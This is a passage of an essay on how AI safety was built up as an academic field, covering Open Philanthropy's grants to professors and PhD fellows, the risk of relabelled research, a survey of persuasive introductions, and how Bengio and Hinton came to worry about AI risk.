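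*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* came partly from people with ties to AI safety funders, so it wasn't a spontaneous sign of mainstream interest. In a blog post of the same title, Karnofsky (2016) disclosed that four of the paper's authors were friends and technical advisers of Open Philanthropy. The authors thanked Karnofsky and Jessica Taylor of MIRI for helpful discussions, and the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants had supported one of them, Paul Christiano. They were skilled in machine learning and already worried about AI risk, and they were writing for colleagues who had the same skill but weren't worried. Karnofsky also recommended the paper to anyone who wanted to know what research Open Philanthropy would be most excited to fund, so a professor could use it as a guide to applying.

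### Talking to professors before paying them

In a 2017 talk to effective altruists, Daniel Dewey, the Open Philanthropy programme officer in charge of AI risk, said he thought academic machine learning already contained people with the right skills. But a research field also needed professors who could take on students, students who wanted to work on the problems, and workshops where they could all exchange ideas. Each was of little use without the others, since a student couldn't easily study AI safety without a professor to supervise the work, and a professor had little reason to offer supervision if no students were asking for it. Dewey expected grants to help with all three at once.

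He said Open Philanthropy's interests were unusual and hard to explain, so he spent a lot of time talking with professors and students about where their interests overlapped with his, rather than simply announcing a competition and waiting for proposals. Some professors received a planning grant for these conversations. Good Ventures' *Stanford University — Percy Liang Planning Grant* records one of $25,000 in March 2017. It paid for Liang, a Stanford professor, to spend significant time on Open Philanthropy's investigation into whether his group should get much more funding.

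Open Philanthropy recommended $1,337,600 for Liang and three graduate students over the four years from July 2017. The stated aims were to build a pipeline of younger researchers, make progress on technical problems, and help establish AI safety as a field. Open Philanthropy later granted Liang another $1.5 million over three years, about 50% more per year. It was evidently satisfied, though an outsider can't tell from the renewal how much of the research was new.

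By the time of his talk, Dewey had found it easier than he expected to reach common ground between what researchers thought they could study productively and what Open Philanthropy thought would matter most for the long-term future. This is encouraging, but it mostly concerns the choice of projects. Liang could agree that a project was worth doing without agreeing on why, and nobody in these conversations had much reason to dwell on the difference. Professors may also have been more agreeable because they were talking to a potential funder, though Dewey presumably took that into account when he formed his expectations.

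### Berkeley and Montreal

The largest early academic grant went to Stuart Russell, who was already worried about AI risk. In August 2016 Open Philanthropy recommended $5,555,550 over five years to launch his Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, 37 times what it later gave MIRI for retraining. Open Philanthropy believed Russell was more focused on the risks it cared about than any other mainstream academic of similar seniority it knew of. So the grant was meant to reach the people around him. His co-investigators and collaborators included professors at Berkeley, Cornell and Michigan, and students curious about AI safety would now have somewhere to go and people to talk to.

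Open Philanthropy also hoped that a well-funded centre at a major university would establish safety as a normal part of machine learning. Its staff saw only a 50% chance that, within two years, the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation in the view of at least one of the funder's technical advisers. The grant provided about $1.1 million a year, so Russell would have to raise the rest elsewhere to meet the spending target. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* records a grant of nearly $12 million for the next five years, more than twice the original sum.

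Funding for Yoshua Bengio's group in Montreal was more purely an attempt to persuade people already in machine learning. Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended $2.4 million over four years, with $1.6 million for Bengio and his co-investigators and $800,000 for Joelle Pineau and Doina Precup at McGill University. Bengio's group was one of the leading deep learning laboratories, and many of the most talented people in the field worked there before moving to other universities or companies. If some of his students became interested in safety, they would bring that interest to their next jobs.

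Open Philanthropy made the grant even though its technical advisers had reservations about some of the directions Bengio had proposed. It let him choose his projects freely, including ones he hadn't thought of yet. It reasoned, fairly, that researchers were bound to disagree about what was promising in a field as new as AI safety. The institute was already well funded and could use only a limited amount of extra money. Bengio estimated that amount at $400,000 a year, and Open Philanthropy gave him the full amount.

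### Workshops and seminars

Open Philanthropy also held a workshop for grantees and potential grantees, which Dewey described as an experiment to see what would happen if academics had to give talks about AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its designers intended. Giving a talk requires a person to think about the subject for at least a few days and to take some position on it in front of colleagues. Dewey was pleased with the result, saying that people quickly took up the problems and explored ideas close to their previous work, but from an angle nearer to what alignment might need.

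He also wanted to support sessions at the main machine learning conferences, since researchers in the field publish mostly at conferences rather than in journals. One existing example was a workshop called "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild". Professors and students organise these events themselves, so some of them had to be interested already for a workshop to happen.

Events could be very cheap. In January 2020 Open Philanthropy recommended $6,500 to bring visiting experts to an AI safety seminar led by Dorsa Sadigh at Stanford. The first large grant to Liang was more than 200 times as large. A seminar can introduce students to a problem and to people who work on it, but it doesn't give them a supervisor or three years to work on it themselves.

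### Paying PhD students directly

Until 2018 Open Philanthropy supported students mainly through grants to their professors, which paid for part of the students' time. Dewey wanted to fund students directly as well. He expected many of the best ideas to come from people who started thinking about alignment early in their careers and had time to explore different approaches. PhD students also already had many of the necessary skills, so he thought funding them was one of the best ways to get experts soon, in case powerful AI arrived quickly.

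Open Philanthropy chose seven people from more than 180 applicants for the first class of the Open Phil AI Fellowship, in 2018. It looked for strong academic records, technical ability and careful reasoning, and for people who wanted to centre their research on AI's large-scale, long-term effects. The last criterion came closest to testing whether applicants were worried about AI risk, but it was a weak test, because someone could be interested in those effects without thinking that they might include human extinction.

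The 2018 class was expected to cost about $1,245,000 over five years. Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class* gives $1,135,000. Both figures were estimates, since future tuition fees and exchange rates were uncertain. UCSB GradPost's *The Open Phil AI Fellowship Now Accepting Applications* (2020) advertised a $40,000 stipend and $10,000 of research support a year, plus tuition and fees, until the end of the fifth year of the PhD. A student funded on those terms for all five years would receive $250,000 before tuition and fees. The 2018 class averaged less, about $178,000 each, probably because most of its members were already partway through their PhDs.

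Fellows could work on whatever they thought would most improve the outcome of progress in AI. Open Philanthropy did publish a list of topics, which fell mostly into three areas:

- Reward learning, which means training a system to work out what people want when nobody can write it down as a score.
- Reliability, which means making sure that a system still behaves well in situations unlike its training, including ones that somebody has set up to fool it.
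- Interpretability, or working out what a trained model is computing.

But these were only examples, and Open Philanthropy encouraged applications on other subjects. It wanted excellent researchers to decide for themselves what was valuable, and planned to bring the fellows together once or twice a year to discuss it.

Three of the seven fellows in the first class worked on topics that easily fitted the published list. Aditi Raghunathan worked on proving that models would remain reliable under attack, Felix Berkenkamp on robots that learn safely, and Ruth Fong on the internal representations of neural networks. The other four did work less clearly related to it. Noam Brown had built the first AI to beat top professionals at no-limit poker, and Chris Maddison, who also worked at DeepMind, studied mathematical tools for training models. Jon Gauthier studied how people acquire and understand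 language, and Michael Janner wanted to reproduce flexible human problem-solving in machines. Open Philanthropy was betting more on very able people who might later turn to safety than on their existing projects.

Four more classes followed. The figures below come from Open Philanthropy's announcements and, for 2019, Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2019 Class*.

| Class | Fellows | Applicants | Estimated cost |
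|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7 | more than 180 | $1,245,000 |
| 2019 | 8 | more than 175 | $2,325,000 |
| 2020 | 10 | more than 380 | $2,300,000 |
| 2021 | 4 | 397 | $1,000,000 |
| 2022 | 11 | no figure given | $1,840,000 |

The classes total 40 fellows and about $8.7 million. The 2021 class originally had five members and a budget of $1.3 million, according to Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2021 Class*, so one member presumably withdrew. Catherine Olsson, who had written the study plan for engineers, helped Dewey run the 2020 round for Open Philanthropy. Applications more than doubled between 2019 and 2020, which suggests that more students had heard of the fellowship and found it attractive. But a generous stipend would attract applicants whether or not they were worried about AI.

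Open Philanthropy advertised its AI fellowship outside its own circles. *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (Bergal, 2021), posted to the Women in Machine Learning mailing list, invited students who already had funding to apply if they liked the mission and the community. For those students, the fellowship would partly replace existing funding, and the main benefit was the company of other fellows.

In Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2022 Class*, seven of the eleven profiles describe work on aligning AI with people's values, preferences or reasoning, whereas none of the 2018 profiles uses the word. Three of the 2022 fellows had interned or done research at Russell's centre, and Russell was supervising a fourth. The Future of Life Institute paid half the cost of five of the eleven fellowships. This partly supports the strategy of persuading machine learning researchers, because the earlier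 grants had helped create places where students could start working on alignment before they applied. But it also means the fellowship was increasingly supporting people who had already chosen the work it was meant to encourage.

### Asking applicants to explain the connection

In 2021 Open Philanthropy appealed more directly to established researchers, stating its concern about AI risk openly rather than framing it as a set of ordinary engineering problems. Its *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment* offered up to $1 million over two years for work on deep learning systems. The introduction described AI systems more capable than people that acquire undesirable goals and pursue power, until humans lose most or all of their influence over the future.

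Applicants had to describe their experiments and what they hoped to learn. They also had to explain how the result would help avoid specific failures of this kind, or otherwise make the loss of human influence less likely. Open Philanthropy advised them to spend most of the proposal on the research itself, but said it would examine the explanation critically. Grantees had to submit a three-page progress report every six months. A grant covered a single project and wasn't renewable, though Open Philanthropy might invite researchers who did outstanding work to apply for more funding.

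Open Philanthropy made the awards in April 2022. Its *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* originally put the total at about $14.5 million. Good Ventures' version, updated in May 2025, puts it at about $16.6 million and lists 24 recipients, nearly all at universities. If the list is complete, recipients got about $690,000 each on average. Eight worked on truthful and honest AI, seven on ways to improve human feedback, six on interpretability, two on measuring and forecasting risks, and one on another topic. They included Ruth Fong, by then at Princeton, and a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, which Etzioni had led.

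So a frank statement of the concern didn't put everybody off. Professors may have found the concern easier to accept in 2021 than they would have in 2016, or the money may have helped. Some recipients, such as David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, had also been close to AI safety for years and didn't need persuading.

Some later grants to academics still funded AI safety research in general, while others paid for specific projects. Open Philanthropy's *Mila AI Safety Research* records another $2 million over two years for general AI safety research at the Montreal institute. Open Philanthropy also recommended $2,937,000 for a Stanford team to build a benchmark, or standard test, of the cybersecurity abilities of language models. It gave Berkeley $100,000 for a short course in summer 2025 on red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make an AI system misbehave. A funder can check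 whether a benchmark exists or a course took place much more easily than whether a professor has changed research direction.

### How researchers could take the money and stay where they were

Relabelling means describing existing research as safety work without changing what is studied. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* made this easy, because its appeal was that the problems looked like ordinary machine learning. One of its suggested experiments was to build a speech recogniser that measures its own uncertainty, so that it doesn't produce confident but wrong transcriptions of people with accents or in noisy rooms. Any company that sells speech recognition wants this too. A group already planning the experiment could honestly call it safety research, accept a grant, and do what it would have done anyway.

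That experiment might still be useful for safety. A researcher's motives don't matter if the only goal is a better speech recogniser, but Dewey wanted people who would spend much of their careers thinking about these problems and who cared about long-term outcomes for humanity. A relabelled project gives the funder a result but not such a person. The difference matters when the researcher next has to choose, for example, between a problem that matters mainly for far more capable systems and one that would improve today's products.

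Relabelling is hard to detect from outside, because a researcher who cares only about accents and one who worries about extinction have to convince the same reviewers. Dewey's workshop raises the same difficulty. The participants' ideas were close to their earlier work, and Dewey thought they were now approaching them from a more useful angle. He may well have been right, as he was there and knew the people. But someone who wanted to keep a research programme and add a funder would also have given a talk connecting the programme to the funder's interests.

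Relabelling could also distort the funder's measure of success. Dewey pointed out that nobody can rerun history to find out whether a grant improved the long-term future, so he planned to track how the field grew. If he counted everyone who published on safety topics, a professor who had merely changed the description of a project would count as growth. To avoid this, he would have had to find out what each person would have done without the grant, which is much harder.

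Even researchers who had switched to safety work could drift away from it. A PhD student needs conference papers and then a job, and the people who decide on both may not care whether the work reduces the risk of catastrophe. Suppose a student finds that a penalty for side effects works in a simulated room with ten vases. The easy next paper would be about a faster method for the same room. Finding out whether the penalty makes sense for a system that acts in the wider world might be more important, but it could take a year and produce nothing publishable.

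Amodei was fairly relaxed about this in 2016. He hoped that interesting results would attract people to safety, and that if too many came, some would move on to other things, as happens in any field. Seth Baum, a risk researcher who was interviewing him, replied that in his experience researchers don't always go where the most important work is, and may crowd into an area because it is popular. Amodei's mechanism works only when the results that excite researchers also reduce the risk. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* was partly an attempt to find problems where this was true.

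Once a grant had started, the funder could do little about either problem. In Montreal, Open Philanthropy planned to talk to Bengio after six months and then once a year, and to decide on renewal in 2020. It expected to stop funding him if he was spending half or more of the money on directions it didn't find promising, so he could have spent nearly half on them without reaching that threshold. His laboratory was well funded and wouldn't have closed if it had lost the grant. Open Philanthropy had even less control over the fellowships, since it promised students support to the end of their fifth year and told them to think for themselves.

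Open Philanthropy deliberately chose not to dictate projects because it wanted ideas it didn't already have, from people who understood machine learning better than its own staff did. The best researchers would also have been the quickest to turn down a restrictive grant. The 2021 call was somewhat more restrictive, asking applicants to explain how their projects related to AI risk and to report regularly. That probably screened out projects with no plausible connection to the risk. But good academics are practised at telling funders why a project matters, so the requirement couldn't show whether applicants believed their explanations.

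### Who should do the persuading

If researchers were to keep working on safety when nobody was checking, they had to find the arguments convincing. A small pilot survey later looked at which introductions to the subject appealed to them. The organisers randomly selected authors of papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the main machine learning conferences, from 2021. About 28 of them read or watched the same eight introductions in a set order. They rated on a scale from 1 to 7 how much they liked each one, and also rated how far they agreed with it and how informative it was. On the three ratings together, the order from best to worst was:

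1. Jacob Steinhardt's "More is Different for AI" (the introduction and first three posts)
2. Vael Gates's talk on how researchers see current and future AI
3. Sam Bowman's case for language researchers to engage with AI safety
4. John Schulman's "Frequent arguments about alignment"
5. Stuart Russell's "Of Myths and Moonshine"
6. Paul Christiano's talk on current work in alignment
7. Ajeya Cotra's essay on why alignment could be hard with deep learning
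8. Joe Carlsmith's talk on existential risk from power-seeking AI

Gates and Bowman were about level, as were Schulman and Russell, but the pattern at the top and bottom of the ranking is fairly clear. Researchers preferred technical pieces by people in their own field and disliked philosophical ones. In their comments they complained about speculation and an emphasis on fear, and asked for empirical evidence. The organisers noted that effective altruists tended to like the three lowest-ranked pieces, by Christiano, Cotra and Carlsmith. People who were already convinced were therefore poor judges of what would convince a machine learning researcher.

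The survey had only 28 readers, who all read the texts in the same order, so it is weak evidence about any single text. Someone who reads Carlsmith after several gentler pieces may react differently from someone who starts with him. More importantly, the survey measured whether people liked the texts and agreed with them, not whether they became more worried or changed their work. One commenter pointed out that the better-liked pieces were less insistent about the risk of extinction. A gentle introduction might persuade more people but leave them working on problems that have little to do with catastrophe, which is also the weakness of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

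The survey also doesn't show whether Steinhardt did well because he was a machine learning professor, because he wrote about things that readers could check, or because he asked them to accept less. Despite these doubts, it would have been sensible to let machine learning researchers do most of the persuading. They knew which objections their colleagues would raise, could suggest a project to start on, and were around every day. According to forum comments on *MILA gets a grant for AI safety research*, Krueger, one of Bengio's students, was running AI safety meetups in Montreal and played a significant part in getting Bengio more interested.

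People like this were scarce. Steinhardt, for example, had advised Open Philanthropy and helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* while also doing his own research. Persuading colleagues took time away from that research. The shortage could ease if some of the researchers who were persuaded went on to persuade others. Bowman, a New York University professor, published his appeal to other language researchers in 2022, the same year Open Philanthropy gave him one of its alignment grants.

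## Who came in by each route

In 2020 Rohin Shah, who had joined Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley, objected to a common story about why people in AI safety disagreed. According to the story, people who started out liking mathematics joined MIRI, people who started out liking machine learning joined OpenAI, DeepMind or Russell's centre, and each group then favoured the kind of research it already knew. In a comment on a question-and-answer thread held by Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, Shah named three people in the second group, including himself, who had not come from machine learning. He had been a PhD student in programming languages before he joined the centre. Adam Gleave, a colleague there, had worked in distributed systems, as far as Shah could remember. Paul Christiano of OpenAI had done his PhD in theoretical computer science.

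A newcomer's degree was a poor guide to their research, which suggests that the dispute between agent foundations and machine-learning-based safety work was not largely a matter of habit. Christiano's degree was in theoretical computer science, which a person can do without ever training a network, so if anything it suited him to MIRI's work. Shah suspected that he and the others had all chosen machine learning because they disagreed with MIRI's approach and thought the alternative would do more good. Max Daniel, whose comment he was answering, accepted the point and said he would edit what he had written. Daniel's background was in pure mathematics, yet he had long doubted agent foundations and been more hopeful about machine learning.

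A handful of people is enough to show that background didn't determine which route someone took, but not that it had no influence. Daniel still had the impression that more people with machine learning backgrounds were entering the field. Shah could speak with authority only about his own reasons.

The careers he listed show that retraining could produce people who set research directions, as well as engineers like Daniel Ziegler, provided they had already spent years learning to do research in another field. Shah and Christiano had done this before they learned machine learning, so they had less to catch up on.

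### Sorting people by worry and training

This section assigns people to a route based on whether they were worried about AI risk before they worked in machine learning, and whether they had trained in machine learning before they took up safety. The table gives the four possible combinations. Firm placements are based on what the people themselves have said, and the others are marked "probably" or "perhaps".

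| Worried before working in machine learning? | Trained in it before taking up safety? | People |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Daniel Ziegler, Rohin Shah; probably Paul Christiano and Adam Gleave |
| No | Yes | Stuart Russell, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton |
| Yes | Yes | Perhaps Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt |
| No | No | Probably Catherine Olsson |

Ziegler most clearly belongs among those who worried about AI risk before they learned machine learning, because he has described becoming convinced through effective altruism and then setting out to learn the subject. Shah weighed MIRI's approach against machine learning and picked the one he thought would do more good, so he had presumably already decided that AI safety was worth working on. Shah is also the source for placing Christiano and Gleave in this group. Olsson seems to have acquired both the concern and the skills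 at about the same time, after she joined OpenAI as a software engineer.

Gleave's case also shows that a yes-or-no question about worry can be too crude. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Adam Gleave*, from August 2019, he gave about a 10% chance that AI safety was as hard as MIRI would argue, and a 20% to 30% chance that it would almost certainly be solved by default. He thought the usual arguments jumped too quickly from a superintelligent machine with the wrong goals to the death of everyone, since such a machine would have to outwit all of humanity rather than one person. Yet he gave a 60% to 70% chance that advanced AI would pose a significant risk of harm without extra safety work, which was enough for him to spend his PhD on safety. He was already at Russell's centre by then, so these figures don't show whether the worry or the machine learning came first.

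Nearly everyone in the table stayed in the field and became known for it, which is why there are public accounts to draw on. The table leaves out the engineers who gave up after trials at OpenAI. It also leaves out professors who accepted a safety grant and then went back to their previous research, because professors whose minds didn't change weren't interviewed about it. The Open Phil AI Fellows are missing because their research profiles show what they trained in but not when they began to worry about AI risk. The number of names in a row is therefore almost no evidence of how well a route worked.

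Most people also described their worry after they had become safety researchers, when it was natural to look back for early signs of it. Bengio says in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that he had been interested in the topic for about a decade, but interviews from the time show that he wasn't worried about losing control of AI in any way that affected his research. Someone who read only the FAQ sentence might mistakenly count him among the people who were worried early.

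### People who already had both

Steinhardt was involved unusually early. In February 2014, when he was a graduate student in computer science at Stanford, he took part in a conversation with Russell about the risks from superintelligent systems, according to notes published by GiveWell (2014). This was two and a half years before Open Philanthropy's large grant to Russell's centre. Open Philanthropy consulted Steinhardt, Amodei and Olah together about machine learning, including its possible future applications and the important research that industry and other funders were neglecting. All three then helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016.

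The people Open Philanthropy asked to explain machine learning don't fit either route well. It wasn't retraining them, since they already knew the field. It doesn't seem to have been converting them either, at least in Steinhardt's case, since he was discussing superintelligence with Russell before the funder had made AI risk a priority. It is harder to establish whether each of them learned machine learning before or after becoming worried about AI risk. Amodei had read Bostrom and Yudkowsky by 2016, but he could have done so before or after he started training neural networks. If he was worried first, he resembles Shah, except that he learned machine learning in an ordinary research job. Otherwise, he was a machine learning researcher whom books or friends persuaded.

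Recruiters on both routes depended on people like these to guide newcomers such as Ziegler or to win over colleagues in machine learning. These people helped make such programmes possible, so a programme could not fairly claim to have produced them.

Grant records can make this mistake easy. Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)* records $1,111,000 over three years for Steinhardt, by then a professor, to fund students working on robustness, learning people's values and combining different people's preferences. Steinhardt had already been discussing the risk for more than five years, so if the grant persuaded anyone, it was his students. But on a list of academic grants, it looks the same as money given to win over a sceptical professor.

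### Russell was worried before the grants

Russell was already an established researcher when he came to the subject, and no large safety grant was on offer. The final chapter of his 1994 textbook was called "What if we succeed?", according to *Professor Stuart Russell's talk*, an account on Calum Chace's website of a lecture Russell gave in Cambridge. According to TIME, he spent the first half of his career making AI more capable and became preoccupied with the question around 2013. The two accounts are compatible, since he could have raised the question in the textbook and still spent most of the next two decades on other work.

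In the winter of 2014 he was on sabbatical in Paris. According to *AI and Uncertainty*, he was riding the Metro to a choir rehearsal, listening to Samuel Barber's *Agnus Dei*, when he had the idea that AI should support moments like that one. Such moments are hard to specify as an objective for a machine, which is the problem that motivates reward learning. The story is second-hand and a little too neat, but it suggests that he was thinking about safety as a research problem by then.

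Russell drafted an open letter in January 2015 calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", and was the first to sign it. In the introduction to an interview with him, republished by the World Economic Forum as *The concerns of an artificial intelligence expert* (2015), the writer says Russell had long been concerned and that rapid progress had made his concerns more urgent. DeepMind's Atari-playing program had particularly struck him, and he remarked that a newborn baby who mastered the games within hours would seem possessed.

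Russell had already discussed his concern about AI risk with GiveWell and put it into a public letter before Open Philanthropy's 2016 grant, so the grant can't have caused it. By then he was doing some of the work of persuading other researchers. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) calls him one of Bostrom's most vocal supporters in AI and retells a story he told colleagues. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read the remark the next day, went for a walk because it irritated him, and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell meant the story for researchers who accepted that advanced AI might be dangerous but were sure it was a very long way off, which was roughly the position of both Bengio and Hinton.

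### Bengio heard the argument for years

Bengio had a safety grant and an early copy of Russell's book on AI risk, and one of his students kept raising the subject with him. If personal persuasion and funding could convert a leading machine learning researcher, they should have converted him, but he did not reorganise his career around AI safety until 2023.

Before the grant, Knight (2016), in *Will Machines Eliminate Us?*, asked Bengio whether AI could start improving itself and become difficult to control. Bengio answered that machines learned slowly, from millions of examples, and only in very specialised ways. He said they were still so stupid that he used to think the field should be called "artificial stupidity". He agreed that people should discuss the consequences of AI, but for the foreseeable future he was more worried about military uses, manipulative advertising and lost jobs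 than about computers taking over.

People on LessWrong discussed this interview in a thread called *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks*. One commenter, a PhD student in Bengio's laboratory, had spoken to him about the issue several times and reported that "he has moved on this issue". That is good evidence that a student could influence him. But in the interview he went only as far as accepting that the subject deserved discussion. Open Philanthropy then gave his group a grant in 2017, and he continued to work mainly on making AI more capable.

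In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, published in August 2023, Bengio wrote that reading a preprint of Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* had made him more aware that people might lose control of superhuman AI. He understood the argument intellectually, but he still thought that human-level AI was decades to centuries away, that society would benefit greatly long before then, and that nobody could design safety mechanisms for systems of an unknown kind. He was glad that some people studied safety, but he kept trying to give neural networks the ability to reason deliberately, which would make them more powerful.

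When ChatGPT came out in late 2022, he first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two he was more impressed than he had expected. GPT-4 was visibly better at reasoning, although as far as he could tell its makers had mostly used more computing power and more or better data. This undermined his previous estimate, because he had assumed that machines could not reason until the field found new ideas, and he had been developing one himself for over two years. He now put human-level AI between 5 and 20 years away, with 90% confidence.

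He signed a public letter asking for more caution about systems more powerful than GPT-4, and started to read more about AI safety. He concluded only then that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable, a conclusion he calls critically important. By his account, the new models came first, then the shorter timeline, and then serious study of the safety arguments. He doesn't mention the 2017 grant in the essay, but he thanks David Krueger, the former student who had pressed him on the subject.

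Bengio gave a more personal explanation in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. He had been hearing the arguments for more than a decade, through Krueger among others, but had looked away because he was working on making AI smarter and wanted to feel good about his work. He now thinks he was "hiding behind" the belief that the danger was far off. He said that reason alone is usually too weak to overcome a feeling like that, and that in his case love for his children overcame it. After ChatGPT, he couldn't live with the idea of carrying on as before.

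The two explanations are compatible, but a recruiter would act differently on each. If Bengio mainly lacked evidence that powerful AI might come soon, better arguments about control couldn't have moved him much in 2017. If he was mainly avoiding an unpleasant thought, someone might have reached him earlier by making the risk feel personal. The 2016 interview gives some support to the first explanation. He offered specific technical reasons for thinking the danger was remote, and many of his colleagues found them convincing. Wiblin, who was interviewing him, also pointed out that either side's views can be explained psychologically, since critics say people who worry about AI have read too much science fiction. Still, Bengio was criticising himself when he gave the psychological explanation, and he knows his own motives better than anyone else does.

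Yoshua Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025 to develop what he calls Scientist AI, a system that would try to understand the world without acting in it. In January 2026 he told Fortune that he was now very confident that people could build AI without hidden goals. LawZero's funders include Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, according to Fortune's *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio believes he's found a technical fix*. The same funder therefore backed him before and after he changed direction, but that isn't evidence that the first grant caused the change.

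### Hinton, and whether the models did the persuading

Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning, is a useful comparison because he changed his mind at almost the same time and had no part in the Montreal grant. He had heard the argument too. At a Royal Society meeting in 2015, The New Yorker reports, he told Bostrom that he didn't expect AI to be achieved before 2070, and that he thought political systems would use it to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, then, Hinton replied that he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

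The reporter then asked whether people could control an AI. Hinton said it was like asking whether a child could control its parents. A baby can, because evolution has wired the mother to respond, but otherwise less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones. He used almost the same comparison nine years later in the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, and his doubts about control had hardly changed. But he now expected superintelligence decades sooner. By December 2024, he saw a 50% chance of AI smarter than people within roughly 5 to 20 years. He said he had always thought superintelligence was a long way off and could be worried about later, and he wished he had thought about it sooner.

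Hinton told Ben Lazarus of *The Spectator* that he had previously ignored the threat to humanity's existence, and that Google's language model PaLM shocked him because it could explain why a joke was funny. In May 2023 he announced that he was leaving Google, partly because of his age. Sara Brown, writing for MIT Sloan, adds that he had changed his mind about the relationship between humans and digital intelligence. Hinton had spent decades building digital networks, and his reasoning was technical. Bengio summarises it from a talk Hinton gave that month. People pass on what they know at about 39 bits a second in speech, while digital networks can exchange what they have learned many orders of magnitude faster. A machine that learned only as well as a person would therefore soon know much more than a person.

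Bengio and Hinton publicly changed their views within a few months of each other, just after language models improved in ways they hadn't expected. This timing suggests that the models influenced them more than outreach did. If outreach had been the main cause, one would expect Bengio to have changed course between 2016 and 2019, and Hinton, who had no such grant, to have changed much later. The PhD student from Bengio's laboratory noticed a smaller effect of the same kind earlier. Returning to the LessWrong thread about six years after the first comment, the student thought GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had helped to change researchers' views somewhat.

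But the models can't be the whole explanation, because thousands of other researchers saw them too. Bengio wrote his 2023 essay partly to understand why top researchers still disagreed so strongly about the danger. An unexpected result can lead researchers to expect powerful AI sooner, or to decide that the task took less intelligence than they had thought. According to The New Yorker, the MIT researcher Tomaso Poggio predicted in October 2014 that it would take at least twenty years of basic research before a machine could describe the content of an image. A month later, Google announced a system that wrote captions for pictures. Poggio decided that it was only associating objects with words and didn't understand what it saw.

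Bengio and Hinton had both heard the argument about control before progress in AI surprised them, so their cases don't show what an equally distinguished researcher would have done without hearing it. Afterwards, Bengio also talked to people who thought everything would be fine, hoping one of them would reassure him, but he was still worried. He now believes that most people change their minds only after hours of almost one-to-one discussion. Years of earlier discussion hadn't been enough to change his own, but they may be why he knew what to worry about once he expected powerful AI much sooner. Most plausibly, outreach gave him the argument that powerful AI could escape control, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 convinced him that this might happen soon. If so, the 2017 grant was at most a small part of why he changed his mind.

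Dewey had favoured recruiting PhD students, partly because they had time to explore, but Bengio told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that he thought switching to AI safety was easier for people who were already established. Many of his students seemed to agree with him that AI was dangerous, but they worried about their careers, their families and earning a good salary. He remembered students of ten or fifteen years earlier as less anxious, though they could expect far smaller salaries. If his memory is right, students may have been easier to recruit at the start of this period than after industry began offering them much higher salaries.

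## Success rates claimed and what they count

The people who ran or studied these programmes counted different things as success. Buck Shlegeris, describing MIRI's retraining grants in 2019, counted the recipients who had replicated papers and those who had found safety jobs. Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, judged whether grants from an effective altruist fund had met expectations. Gates (2023), in *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, looked at whether an interview about AI risk had changed the minds of machine learning researchers. Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* and the *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* give counts for fellowships of the 2020s, which offer a few months of research or training. The retrospective covers people who stayed on after the main phase of MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with research mentors.

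| People counted | What counted as success | Result | Who counted, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI retraining recipients who had finished | Replicating several papers | 2 of 2 | Shlegeris, November 2019 |
| MIRI retraining recipients who had finished | Getting a safety job | 1 of 2 | Shlegeris, November 2019 |
| Long-Term Future Fund grantees of all kinds | Doing at least as well as expected | 11 of 23 | Sempere, 2021 |
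| Machine learning researchers | Saying in the interview that they had changed their mind | 24 of 58 | Gates, early 2022 |
| Machine learning researchers | Reporting a lasting effect on their beliefs | 42 of 82 | Gates, five to six months later |
| Machine learning researchers | Reporting a new action at work | 12 of 82 | Gates, five to six months later |
| Alumni and current members of nine fellowships | Working in AI safety | about 80% of more than 600 | Clay, mid-2020s |
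| MATS extension participants | Working full-time on AI safety | 61% of a group of 36 | MATS, within five months of the programme |

Half of the people who finished MIRI's program got a safety job, and about half of the researchers Gates followed up with said their hour-long conversation had a lasting effect on their beliefs. Gates's figure is based on how people remembered the conversation, not on what jobs they took.

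### One job from two completed grants

To see how little MIRI's result can establish, let p be the chance that a finisher gets a safety job. Suppose that, before hearing any results, a funder considers every value of p from 0 to 1 equally likely. This starting assumption is called a uniform prior. For a given p, the probability of one success and one failure in two tries is 2p(1 − p). That is highest when p is one half and close to zero when p is near 0 or 1. Bayes' rule weights each value of p by this probability, which gives the density

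6p(1 − p).

About 95% of the area under the curve lies between 0.09 and 0.91. With data on only two people, the true rate could be anywhere from about one finisher in eleven to ten in eleven.

Knowing the outcome of the third grant wouldn't have narrowed the range much. A second safety job would have made it roughly 19% to 93%, and a second miss would have made it roughly 7% to 81%. Even if ten of twenty finishers had got safety jobs, the range would still be about 30% to 70%, although that would at least rule out a programme that almost never works.

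The evidence that the teaching worked is slightly better. Both people who finished replicated several papers, and the same calculation for two successes out of two gives a range of 29% to 99%. These ranges apply only to people like those Shlegeris picked, so a programme that advertised openly to programmers could have done much better or much worse.

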